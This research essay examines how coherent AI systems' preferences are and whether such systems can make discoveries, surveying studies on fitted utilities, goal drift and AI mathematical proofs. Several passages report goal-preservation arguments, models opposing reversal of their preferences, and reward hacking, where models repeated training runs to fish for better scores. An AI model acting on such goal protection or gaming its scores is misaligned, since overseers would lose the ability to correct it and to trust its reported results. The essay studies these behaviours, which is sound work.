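The agent that wants to stand at old place 3 has coherent preferences that completely rank the four places it knows about. Its goal is incomplete only with respect to a fifth place it has not thought of. When it discovers the longer corridor, it can adopt either "second from the right" or "third from the left" and follow it consistently from then on. Both fit everything it wanted before, so a forecaster who knew its utility function exactly could not have predicted which it would choose.

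Omohundro's argument gives this agent no reason to prefer one reading to the other, because the two have the same value in every situation the agent can describe. But it gives the agent a reason to avoid discoveries that might lead it to act against its present goal. Good's theorem on the value of free information assumes that the agent will later choose as it now plans to, and a bad translation of the goal would break that assumption.

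Suppose an agent expects a utility of 5 if it keeps its present model of the world. A better model would raise this to 8 if the agent's goal carried over, but if the goal was mistranslated, the agent's later actions would have a utility of 0 by its present goal. If the probability of a mistranslation is q, the better model has an expected utility of 8(1 − q), so the agent should refuse it if q is above 3/8. Everitt and colleagues describe a related case, in which a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into an agent that does not learn. An agent that protects its goals this strictly would give up some discoveries unless it trusted its way of translating those goals into new models.

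## What today's AI systems show about coherence and discovery

Most of today's advanced AI systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. Researchers can give them thousands of choices and check whether a utility function fits their answers. Some have begun to make discoveries, which Villarreal thought an agent with coherent preferences could not do consistently.

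### Utility functions fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers varied the order of the options in case it affected the answer.

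Language models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treated the utility of each outcome as a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

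The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of an election. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

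Yudkowsky argues that more capable systems will look more coherent, and these models did. But he attributes coherence to the losses that dominated strategies cause, and the study did not test that explanation. Larger models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from much the same text. A model might become more coherent simply by getting better at imitating coherent writers.

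The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive choices as a sign of more complete preferences, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap and might always pick the same option out of habit. To find gaps, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changed, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album.

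### Preferences in other situations

A model's answers about parrots and elections may have little to do with how it behaves elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fit. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they preferred.

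Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or bottom third of its own ranking. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing these promises. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the instructions in other ways.

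| First version of the instructions | Second version | How often the first produced the better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor will fund something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A simple appeal improved the models' work, so they were capable of doing better. An expected-utility maximiser that believed the promise would have tried harder for the outcome it preferred, unless the drawbacks of the extra effort outweighed the benefit of a better chance. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did not ignore it altogether, since their work got worse when the sponsor offered to fund something harmful.

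The fitted utilities also depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five other models for such comparisons, both with no context and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models kept roughly the same order among broad categories of outcome, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5, enough to turn a rate of 10 into 4 or 25.

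Rates that vary this much could expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose it values one X at 25 Ys while writing a video script and at 10 Ys otherwise. It will give 20 Ys for an X while writing the script, then swap the X for 15 Ys afterwards, losing 5 Ys overall. A utility function that depends on context would still fit these choices, but a forecaster who had measured the rate in one context could not rely on it in another.

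### Direct tests of the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. When it reasoned this way, one small model, Qwen3-4B, chose almost exactly by expected value between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds. But it strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance to one with an unknown chance, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn. That preference would violate the axioms only if the model also avoided the unknown chance when betting on the opposite outcome. Tak and colleagues could also stop the model from gambling at all by telling it to feel mild fear.

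Newer models behave similarly with money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models took at least 94 per cent of the gambles whose average payoff was higher than the sure sum, and at most 10 per cent of those whose average payoff was lower. However, prospect theory best described the choices of eight of the nine. In this model of human choice, people distort probabilities and judge results as gains or losses. Distorting probabilities violates independence. By contrast, transitivity scores in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.

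Moral choices were less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of dilemmas in which moral principles conflict. A single ranking of the principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 pairings of model and dilemma set. Only eight pairings passed a stricter test that required the model to choose the higher-ranked principle at least 90 per cent of the time.

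Coherence in these models therefore depends on the subject. Bales predicted roughly this for advanced AI, expecting it to be coherent mainly in situations it often encounters or where others might exploit it. Questions about gambles with stated odds are common in textbooks, and a model can answer them by arithmetic. Others can still exploit a model's inconsistencies, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers built Dutch books and money pumps that worked against language models.

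### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A different line of research looks at how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that makes mistakes will make the same mistake every time, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. They ran models on each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

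Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each try it four times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
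|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the probability a model assigned to each answer, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed.

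Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to disconnection. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had markedly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

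Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but these results were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

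Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to about a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged. But an agent that acts in the world often cannot undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes better at everything. For example, if bias² falls from 8 to 0.2 and variance from 2 to 0.8, total error falls by 90 per cent, but error-incoherence rises from 20 to 80 per cent. He also pointed out that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

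Members of the research team replied in the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. They agreed that parts of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They defended the results on size by saying that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of three settings. However, neither setting is strong evidence about superintelligence. One is the small imitation task, and the other is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, organisations and AI models.

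The result on reasoning length is firmer, though its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

Error-incoherence also differs from violating the axioms. Yudkowsky's pizza diner pays one cent each time he goes round the same circle of preferences. His loss never varies, so his error-incoherence is zero, even though his circular preferences violate the axioms. An agent that thinks four answers equally likely and picks one at random violates no axiom, but half of its error is variance if error is measured as the squared distance between its choice and the right answer.

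The study therefore does not bear on whether an agent that makes discoveries can rank its options. It is more relevant to the forecast that a misaligned system will pursue one wrong goal over a long task. If most of the remaining error in long tasks is variance, a single mistaken goal could not explain it. However, a system trained on the wrong objective might still pursue that objective very consistently.

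### Goals during long tasks

Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), measured "goal drift", an agent's departure over time from the goal in its instructions. They exposed agents to competing goals, or had them pursue another goal as a means to the instructed one, and then compared their behaviour with a neutral baseline. Some runs were longer than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. All the agents in the study drifted more in settings that put pressure on them and required them to adapt over a long period.

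Newer agents keep to their goals more reliably than older ones, but they can copy another agent's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models held to this goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often continued in the same direction.

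Omohundro's argument predicts that an agent will protect its goals from such influences. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign of this when they asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models' answers showed more opposition to reversals of strong preferences. But these were only answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that today's models resist attempts to change them.

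The hedge-fund agents' behaviour has at least two explanations. They may have lost the original goal, or they may have treated the earlier record as evidence of what their instructions meant. In the second case they would resemble the agent in Petersen's example that keeps one rule and revises its belief about which utility function is right. An observer who sees only the trades cannot easily tell which has happened. In either case, a user had assigned the goal, so the drift does not show whether the model has more lasting goals of its own.

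### Discoveries in mathematics and machine learning

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, were not yet open-ended. The same year, Villarreal doubted that machines could match the generality of humans if they could not take abstractions as goals. AI systems have since produced much stronger evidence of discovery than was available to either Hughes and colleagues or Villarreal.

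In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks, so they evidently learned from it.

In October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way of encoding information. Another result settled a quantum computing question that Aaronson had helped pose in 2007, and the answer was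 the opposite of what most experts expected.

These results were novel to the people best placed to predict them, but it is less clear whether they are learnable. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, though an AI model pieced together one of its central claims for her from statements scattered through the text. She thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it. People were also still working on the subject themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

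No list of results can prove that a system is open-ended, because the definition requires novelty to continue forever. It also requires each result to help the observer predict later ones, and nobody has measured whether these results do. Still, they make it hard to argue that foundation models can only repeat variations on what people already know.

The record in machine learning is weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved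 no real improvement.

The test had a definite score, so the models did not fail for lack of a clear target, though Villarreal might see their failure as a sign that machines still struggle with open-ended goals. Two newer models that already had information about the human method also failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one. The models may also lack some of what an open-ended system needs to build on its own work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

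### Training rewards and a system's own goals

Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, the attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The systems behind the mathematical results were probably trained this way. If so, a fixed scoring rule helped produce systems that make surprising discoveries. AlphaGo was an earlier example, but it was limited to a board game, and mathematics allows far more varied methods.

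They also count against Villarreal's claim that an agent can aim at a discovery only if its goal is something other than a particular state of the world. Nobody could have described the Unique Games proof beforehand, but the program Lean can check whether a formal proof is valid, so an agent could aim at any proof that Lean accepts.

Villarreal could reply that the goal of a system trained to solve whatever problem a user gives it is a function with unknown inputs. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't make the system's preferences incoherent, because a policy can cover every problem a user might give. A better reply is that few sciences have anything like Lean. Aaronson describes the people these results affect as those who cared about "crisply-stated problems".

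However, the system's goal may differ from the scoring rule. The training algorithm uses the score to change the model, but the model may never represent the score or pursue it. Suppose developers reward a system whenever Lean accepts its proof. The system might come to want to prove true theorems, to have Lean accept its proofs, or to win its developers' approval. Or it might have no overall goal, only many habits that tend to produce proofs. All of these earn the same reward as long as they lead to the same proofs. The goal of standing at old place 3 in de Blanc's corridor was ambiguous in the same way.

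Mazeika and colleagues likewise warn against confusing the reward used to train a model with the model's own values. For a related reason, Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the difference between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. A model with no bias of the first kind could still fail to do what its developers intended.

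Owen and Bye's test illustrates how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, but they say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

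The discoveries therefore show that developers can get a system that discovers things without rewarding novelty for its own sake, at least where a test of success exists. They do not show whether these systems have coherent preferences. A fixed reward may have produced a system with contradictory goals, so a defender of expected utility cannot cite the reward as evidence of coherence.

A more direct test would combine the two kinds of research by asking a system that makes discoveries to choose repeatedly between projects with unpredictable results, then checking whether one ranking fits its choices. A poor fit would not show that discovery requires incoherence, because the system might make discoveries despite being incoherent. To test that claim, researchers would have to train the system to choose more consistently and see whether it discovered less.
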